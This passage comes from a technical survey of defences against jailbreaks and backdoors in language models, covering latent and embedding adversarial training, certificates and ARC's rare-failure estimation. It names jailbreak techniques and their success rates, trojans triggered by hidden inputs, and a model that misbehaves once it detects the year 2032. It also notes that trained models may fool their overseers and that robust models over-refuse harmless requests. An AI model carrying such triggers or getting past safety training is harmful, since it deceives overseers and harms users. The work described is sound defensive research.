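so training raises the margin under attack. Without step 3, the model could do this by refusing everything. The margin also has no upper limit, so Xhonneux and colleagues almost stop pushing on each term once it passes a cutoff.

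Their second method, CAPO, doesn't need ordinary conversations. It takes the difference between the margin under attack and the original model's margin without an attack, and penalises the squared distance of this difference from a fixed target. This gives the margin a finite target, as the teacher's soft labels do in AD-CERT.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds δ to the activations of a hidden layer instead. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024), the adversary only tries to make the correct answer less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted version that pushes the model towards a particular harmful reply. The attack perturbs four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on δ for each,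 and changes only the activations at the request's tokens. To preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues either add ordinary conversations to the training or penalise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's.

These settings take some tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a baseline, limits the length of δ to 6, takes 16 gradient steps per attack, and trains for 500 steps. Casper and colleagues warn that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) describes a related method that builds its perturbation by removing the features associated with refusals.

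### Training against unknown triggers

Casper and colleagues wanted to remove failures for which they had no examples. They planted trojans, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then trained the models on clean data, without the triggers, while attacking the models' internal activations.

On an image classifier, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under 18 attacks not used in training. The gain, measured as the area under the trade-off curve, was 68% larger than the gain from training with pixel attacks. The gain was also 68% larger for trojans triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% larger for trojans triggered by natural features of an image. On Redwood's injury data, LAT's advantage over training with embedding attacks was about 1%.

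On Llama-2-7B-chat, latent adversarial training (LAT) removed trojans better than training with embedding attacks on one set of training data, but worse on another. In some runs, training with any of the three types of perturbation (latent attacks, embedding attacks or random noise) entrenched the trojans further.

Targeted attacks did better. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five language models that contained trojans to prefer harmless replies, without using the triggers in training. A reward model scored the models' replies to prompts containing the trigger. One model's average score was −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after latent adversarial training (LAT). This method requires a rough idea of the bad behaviour but no knowledge of the trigger.

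LAT also helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3-8B, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
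| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

The last model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama-2, the same method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Sheshadri and colleagues still jailbroke the Llama-3 model by hand.

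They also used LAT to make models forget hazardous knowledge. Retraining repeatedly on just two examples recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained without LAT and 59.9% in models trained with it. Much of the knowledge was therefore still easy to recover.

### Robustness to text and the problem of refusals

Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training on embedding attacks also protects models against text attacks. They used five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of attack and 40 harmful requests. All five models became more robust, though PAIR still often succeeded against two. On Zephyr-7B, PAIR succeeded on 10% of the requests after CAT, compared with 40% for R2D2. The same fine-tuning without attacks did not improve robustness.

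Some of the apparent robustness came from models refusing harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless questions in the same style as the harmful ones. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) later reported that R2D2 answered only 30% of them, while CAT answered 97.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that their own models and R2D2 refused requests phrased as commands but accepted the same requests phrased politely, whether or not they were harmful. The harmful training requests were mostly commands, so the models had partly learned to refuse commands.

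MixAT covers more kinds of phrasing by combining both types of attack. It rewrites the harmful request as persuasive text and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewrite. Its allowed set is therefore a collection of small balls, one around each rewrite. The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B on 40 harmful requests. The attack on a request counts as successful if any of seven methods worked. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered, out of 250 from XSTest, a test for excessive refusals.

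| Training | Some attack succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues' released model | 40% | 63.6% |
| Rewrites only | 70% | 84.4% |
| Rewrites and embedding attacks, separately | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 25% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 15% | 47.6% |

Perturbing the rewrites worked better than training on the two kinds of attack separately. The training attacks also had to be updated as the model changed. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated them all in advance against the original model, the success rate of attacks on MixAT rose from 25% to 52.5%.

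Training Zephyr-7B with MixAT cost about $11, or about $80 with GCG suffixes added, compared with $192 for R2D2. But Llama-3-8B trained with MixAT refused 60% of the harmless requests, so users would give up usefulness for much of the robustness. MixAT also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters, where at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of the harmful requests and the model answered 47.2% of the harmless ones.

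### Natural rewrites that the training missed

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found a large gap in this protection. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate requests that might have led to a given harmful reply. The resulting prompts read more like natural text than GCG's suffixes do and also work on models other than the one under attack.

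For their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), they generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 most effective and ran CAT on those. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours.

| Training | GCG | Diffusion prompts | Any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
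| LAT | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts without embedding attacks | 20% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

(The last column uses XSTest again, but the original model scores 66% here and 98% in the MixAT comparison, so the refusal rates in the two tables are not comparable.)

In MixAT's own evaluation, at least one attack succeeded against MixAT with GCG on only 15% of requests, but a single new kind of attack succeeded on 77% of behaviours. The comparison gives DAT an advantage, because DAT was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator that produced the strongest test attack. A different generator might expose a similar weakness in DAT.

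The table also shows why both parts of DAT are needed. Training on diffusion prompts alone protected the model against other diffusion prompts, but attacks that make many small random changes to a request still succeeded 88% of the time. Adding embedding attacks to the training reduced their success rate to zero.

People can also spread an attack over several turns of a conversation. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that experienced human attackers working this way beat the combined success rate of six automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points on three openly available defences, including LAT.

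### Why a small ball does not contain the real attacks

Robustness to relaxed attacks guarantees robustness to real ones only if the relaxed set contains every real attack. The triangle relaxation of a ReLU meets this condition. Casper and colleagues call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks, which is true if the adversary can choose any activations, but generally not if the perturbation is limited.

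In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, ε was between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding. Two embeddings of average length differ by at most 10% of that length only if they are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.995. Few pairs of words are likely to be that similar, so the original request may be the only real text in the set. Adding a suffix or rewriting the request also usually changes the number of tokens, but the set contains only lists of the original length.

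The small network shows what can go wrong when the limit is too small or too large. Suppose the adversary starts at h = (0, 0) and may move up to a distance r.

| r | Lowest margin in the ball | Does the ball contain every real h? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 − √2 ≈ 1.09 | no |
| 2 | 2.5 − 2√2 ≈ −0.33 | yes |

The true worst-case margin is 0.5. With r = 1, even a perfect search of the ball overestimates this margin, because every h that an input can produce with a margin of 0.5 is at least √2 from the center. With r = 2, the ball contains every h that an input can produce, but it also contains (1.41, 1.41), which no input produces. Including that point makes a safe network look unsafe.

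Language models face the same trade-off. Hu and colleagues limited the number of gradient steps but not the size of the perturbation δ. In principle, the adversary could then turn the request into any other text of the same length, including one that the harmful reply naturally follows. No useful model could resist every such change. In practice, a few gradient steps explore only a small part of the possible changes, so the number of steps acts as an informal limit.

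Experiments show that training on a small ball can still help outside it. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four models, all versions of Gemma, and these methods already do well against attacks like GCG.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) partly explains why perturbing embeddings during training helps models resist altered prompts. Fu and Wang studied simplified transformers that learn linear relationships from examples in the prompt, and proved an upper bound on the error when an attacker alters some of those examples. The bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. It also depends on how much the embedding matrix stretches different directions,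 so they added a penalty that evens out this stretching. The penalty gave a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness on six real language models, although the theorem does not cover those models.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier result on adversarial suffixes, which similarly suggests that training on short suffixes can protect against much longer ones. Such results give reason to expect some protection outside the training set, but they do not show that it extends to every rewrite.

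If a search of 10 or 16 gradient steps finds no attack, that does not certify that none exists, even inside the ball. When a rewrite breaks a model trained with LAT, the activations it produces may have been outside the ball, or inside it but missed by the search. The margin also does not cover every failure, because it compares one safe reply with one harmful reply, and a model can give harmful information in many other words.

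Newer work mostly reduces the compute needed for training or changes which attacks the training emphasises. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains only small, low-rank changes to the model's activations and finds that these should cover the last part of the prompt and avoid very late layers. Neither this method nor a better search for attacks would provide a certificate.

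### Certificates for language models

Existing certificates for language models cover much narrower threats than "any request in any wording". SmoothLLM, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, adapts randomised smoothing to text. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. The proof assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, whereas *Towards Realistic Guarantees* assumes that it fails with some probability.

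Both versions need information about the attack. Suppose each altered copy independently has a 20% chance of still jailbreaking the model. With 11 copies, the majority vote fails about 1.2% of the time. If the chance is 60%, as it might be for a naturally worded rewrite that stays readable despite a few typos, the vote fails about 75% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy.

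Other certificates apply to limited changes in the text. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) considers changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as replacing words with synonyms. It reports tighter bounds and less computation than earlier methods, which deleted words or used simple denoising. But a guarantee about synonyms does not cover a new sentence structure, a translation or a conversation over several turns.

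Verifiers that bound the activations directly are still limited to small models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings for models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, in a bounded neighbourhood of one input. One of its bounds uses layer normalisation, which rescales d activations so that they average zero and their squares add up to d. No activation can then be larger than √(d − 1), or about 27.7 for the 768 activations in the smallest GPT-2. This stops errors from growing without limit through the layers, but the bound does not shrink with the perturbation, so it can be very loose.

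*BlockCert* (2025) studies models as large as TinyLlama, a chatbot with 1.1 billion parameters, but it certifies bounds only for selected parts of that model and only near particular inputs. For the whole model, it combines a machine-checked theorem with errors measured on a set of test prompts, and it explicitly claims no guarantee for all inputs.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives certified guarantees for generated text, including an agent's calls to software tools. These guarantees cover adversaries who tamper with the training data, so they do not rule out a jailbreak of a model trained on untampered data.

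## Certificates that estimate the probability of failure

For a language model, an estimate may have to replace a proof. Christiano's 2018 post did not explain the "subtle statistical interpretation" of the dual, but his later work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests what it could mean. Someone would argue from a model's weights that it fails with a certain probability, rather than prove that it never fails. They would revise this estimate if anyone pointed out a correlation that the argument had missed.

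The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a detector C that reads the output of a model M and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. An adversary chooses a probability distribution D over inputs to make a catastrophe as likely as possible, while training changes M to make it less likely. The detector is a judge like those in the section on missing specifications. Even if it never makes a mistake, the probability of a catastrophe still has to be worked out, and it may be far too small to measure by running the model.

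### Proving how often a network is right

The small transformers from the first section, which output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, show how much can actually be proved. Gross and colleagues proved bounds on the networks' accuracy by first working out how they operate, a kind of research called mechanistic interpretability. Each network has one attention step, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The network then copies whichever number has the most weight, usually the largest.

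There are 64^4 possible sequences, about 17 million. A shorter proof checks only the "pure" ones, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This reduces the number of cases to the order of 64^3. For example, if a network is correct on every pure sequence made from 40, 7 and 5, and on every one made from 40, 7 and 12, it must also be correct on the sequence 5, 40, 12, 7, because attention is a weighted average.

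Even shorter proofs bound parts of the network separately, which again relaxes the constraints on the adversary. Suppose the margin contains y − y, where y is between 0 and 10 and the two terms come from different parts of the network. The terms always cancel, but if we bound them separately, the adversary can use y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, for a total of −10. If we know that the second part depends mostly on y, we can move its average trend into the first part before bounding the two parts separately. Gross and colleagues used a trick of this kind to double the guaranteed accuracy with almost no change in proof length.

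| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Pure sequences | 2^25 | 95.31% | 2^14 |
| Parts bounded separately, with the trick | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Parts bounded separately, without it | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| With simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

The last column counts the unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the structure that the proof assumes. Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer unexplained dimensions and to give looser bounds.

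The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. Some of the short proofs assume that the attention a number receives depends only on its size. This is nearly true of all 151 networks, and the same proof strategy gave higher bounds for the networks where it was closer to true. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two follow-up studies, therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, with a good explanation being one that leads to a short proof with a tight bound.

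The main obstacle is noise. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound useless. For example, suppose a network makes 100 small errors, each +1 or −1, and fails if they add up to more than 30. A proof that uses no other information about the errors must allow for a total of 100. If the errors are independent, however, the total is typically about 10 and exceeds 30 well under 1% of the time. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound, and suggest replacing the worst case with a heuristic guarantee about the typical case.

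### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes how such a guarantee might work. If we know the averages of X and Y but not how they are related, we estimate the average of XY as the product of the two averages, and we keep this estimate until someone gives a reason to change it.

Their first example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, the chance that both are true is 1/(ln x)², and summing this over all x up to one million predicts about 6,250 pairs. Someone may then object that x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even, so if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes has the opposite effect. These corrections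 raise the estimate by 32%, to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

The same argument predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by 1. But one number in each such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. A single counterargument can therefore overturn an estimate.

We can apply this to the small network from the first section, which fails if h1 + h2 reaches 2.5. Suppose we choose x1 and x2 at random from the square. Each unit, taken alone, has a probability density of (2 − h)/4 at any output h between 0 and 2. If we presume that the two units are independent, the probability of failure is the integral of the product of their densities over the region where h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5:

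1.5^4 / (24 × 16) ≈ 1.3%.

A counterargument is that when both units are active, h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which cannot exceed 2. A single unit cannot exceed 2 either, so the estimate falls to zero. Because this counterargument is a proof, no later argument can raise the estimate again.

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It always gives an estimate, whereas a proof checker returns "unknown" if it can accept neither a proof nor a disproof. The estimates should behave like averages, so that the estimate for X + Y is the sum of the estimates for X and Y. They should also be consistent with any proofs supplied, and should not change when arguments are reordered or repeated or when irrelevant ones are added. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their conditions.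 Their best attempt sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### Failures too rare to sample

For the small network, sampling would have been a better guide than the first heuristic estimate, because it would never have found a failure. But sampling cannot distinguish a failure rate of zero from a very low one. If N random inputs produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. If the true rate is p, the typical error of a sampling estimate is about √(p/N). When p is below 1/N, this is larger than p, which is the error from guessing zero without running the model.

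An argument about structure doesn't have this limit. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10^−18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to see one such case, but roughly three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. If the first condition in fact always causes the second, the estimate rises a millionfold to 10^−12, but sampling a few million runs would be unlikely to reveal this kind of error.

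### Rare outputs of small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a transformer ranks a particular token first on random inputs from a specified distribution. They used models with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens that ranked first between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They found the true rates by running each model about four billion times. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

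One group of methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that produce the rare token, drew more inputs like them, and corrected for the resulting bias. For example, if an input is drawn 1,000 times more often than it normally would be, each draw counts as 1/1,000.

The other group, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to its internal activations or output scores, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. It doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. One version splits each activation into two parts and assumes they are independent. This lets it combine the first part of any sample with the second part of any other, so 65,000 samples give about four billion combinations.

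Both groups of methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Importance sampling counts as an attack here, since it depends on finding real failures. It has the same weakness as other attacks, because the estimate leaves out any kind of failure that the search misses. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower such an estimate generalises adversarial training. They argue that stronger guarantees will need new methods.

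ARC's approach is closer to activation extrapolation. In the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a researcher who had worked on that approach called the paper a negative result for it, but not a conclusive one, because these were only the first experiments.

Sampling methods have also improved. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works on the same problem and splits a rare event into stages. It estimates how often the target token reaches a modest score, then how often it reaches each higher score given that it has reached the one before. Nine stages with a probability of one in ten each would multiply to one in a billion. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study rare failures that arise because language models choose their words partly at random.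 A prompt that nearly always gets a safe reply may occasionally get a harmful one, and with billions of queries a day, this will happen somewhere.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC calls the estimates it wants "mechanistic", but has no formal definition of the word. Its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. The rule applies to every part of the model as well as its final output.

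ARC illustrates the rule with a question about whole numbers. Each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average of these values for all numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1. A sampling estimate would be 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the two values are equally common and that one number's value is unrelated to the next. The checked numbers then add 40 to the sum and the unchecked numbers are still expected to add 0, so the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.

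The mechanistic estimate is much closer here. If the values behave like independent coin tosses, their average over N numbers should not be much larger than 1/√N, which is about 0.00003 in this case. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the average stays roughly within this bound as N grows, and the averages computed for numbers in this range also stay roughly within it.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator whose average squared error is no larger than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people don't have to understand it because an algorithm reads it. To prevent the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly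 chosen questions about the network. In the worst case, ARC hopes only to match sampling, but it expects to do much better on trained networks because they have more structure to exploit.

### Beating sampling on random networks

The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network over Gaussian inputs without running it on any input. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the plain kind of network introduced in the first section.

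The method tracks cumulants, which are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order cumulants are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. The procedure is:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. At each linear step, calculate the new cumulants from the weights.
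3. At each layer of ReLUs, approximate the new cumulants with a formula that ignores those above a chosen order K.
4. At the output, read off the average.

If the small network's inputs were standard Gaussians, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would each have a variance of 2. The average of ReLU(z) for a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ is about 0.4σ, or 0.564 here, so the average margin is 2.5 − 2 × 0.564 = 1.37. This calculation is exact because the network has only one layer of ReLUs. The outputs of that layer are not Gaussian, so any further ReLUs would require the approximation in step 3.

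Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width of the network. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they believe it could extend to others such as ReLU.

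They then made the output a rare event by replacing the last layer of ReLUs with units that return 1 only if their input is above 3. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, the method's error stayed below 30% for probabilities around two in a million, 100 times lower than sampling can measure with the same budget. The method beat every alternative they tried until the probability was almost 10,000 times below that limit.

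These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. In the current code, steps that account for few of the operations take most of the running time, though Wu and colleagues expect more engineering to fix this.

Such an estimate can also serve as a training loss, like the certified bounds in the section on training, and lowering it doesn't require an example of the failure. So far, Wu and colleagues have tested this only by training a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random network with 16. It was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only while the weights are still random.

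### Does the estimate guarantee anything?

An estimated failure rate of 10^−18 does not rule out a failure, and it applies only to inputs from the distribution D. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If D contains only today's requests, the model's failure rate on D may be zero.

A low enough estimate still provides some protection when the inputs change. If no input is more than K times as likely in deployment as it is under D, the failure rate in deployment is at most K times the rate under D. A true rate of 10^−18 would remain at most one in a billion even if some inputs became a billion times more common. This bound does not help with the factors of RSA-2048, because publishing them could make them far more than a billion times as likely to appear in an input. ARC's answer is to let the adversary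 choose D, so that training also covers distributions on which the model is likely to fail.

If the allowed set is finite and D gives every input the same probability, a low enough failure rate is a worst-case guarantee. The small image from the section on exact certificates has 5^3072 allowed versions, so a single failing version would give a failure rate of about 10^−2147, and any lower rate must be zero. Sampling could never establish a rate that low, but an argument about structure could in principle produce an estimate that small.

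The more serious problem is that the estimated failure rate could be lower than the true one. A certificate's bound can never exceed the margin of a real attack, but the estimate has no such guarantee. Attacks can therefore test the estimate. If someone finds failures that make up one in a million inputs, an estimate of one in a billion is wrong and the argument behind it needs revision. The estimate could still be too low even if nobody finds any failures.

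### When the argument leaves something out

An estimate can be far off because the argument behind it leaves out one important fact. In the small network, the estimate of 1.3% came from ignoring the dependence between the two units. Checking their inputs for correlation would not have revealed it, because the correlation between x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is exactly zero, and the first nonzero joint cumulant is of order four. The omission made a safe network look unsafe here, but in the example of the three conditions, the same kind of omission made a catastrophe look a million times less likely than it was.

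Adding valid arguments does not always improve an estimate either. Christiano and colleagues consider a sum A + B + C in which each term is +1 or −1. With no other information, the best estimate is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate less accurate. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead an estimator in this way.

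ARC replies that if a network behaves very differently from what a heuristic argument predicts, some structure should explain the difference, and adding that structure to the argument should correct the estimate. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. It is a conjecture, and even if it is true, the explanation could be very hard to find. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. Any analysis of a finished model would fail if the network's weights were scrambled in this way.

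ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, recording each new structure as it forms. It hopes this will take no more computation than the training itself, so the total would at most roughly double. But ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, raised a related objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He argued that some of what a network learns is plain facts about the world with no deeper explanation, so it is unclear which regularities need explaining and which the estimator may take as given. A researcher who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC's answers had become much clearer and easier to prove wrong, though perhaps no more comforting.

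ARC is willing to learn some facts about the inputs from samples, such as how often people ask for homework help, because nobody has optimised the world to mislead the estimator. But training has optimised the model to look good, and possibly to fool its overseers, so ARC wants to analyse the model mechanistically.

### From random networks to trained ones

None of these methods has produced a useful estimate for a large trained model. Gross and colleagues' transformers have a single attention layer and solve a toy problem, and Wu and colleagues' strongest results are for untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the programme to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. The inductive step would extend the estimates through training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

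Even very small trained networks are hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a set of challenging tests for interpretability. In June 2026, ARC also announced a contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says that doing the same for trained networks is the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

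Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He notes that nobody can yet calculate from the weights of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, how often it will solve randomly generated maths problems, so the only way to find out is to run it. He thinks such behaviour very likely has a good explanation in principle, as surprising results in mathematics and physics nearly always turn out to have. ARC's plan also requires that finding the explanation not be much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of this below 50%.

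He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He still considers it the most promising single backup plan if more conventional alignment methods fail. If ARC's approach is wrong, he thinks its researchers have a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
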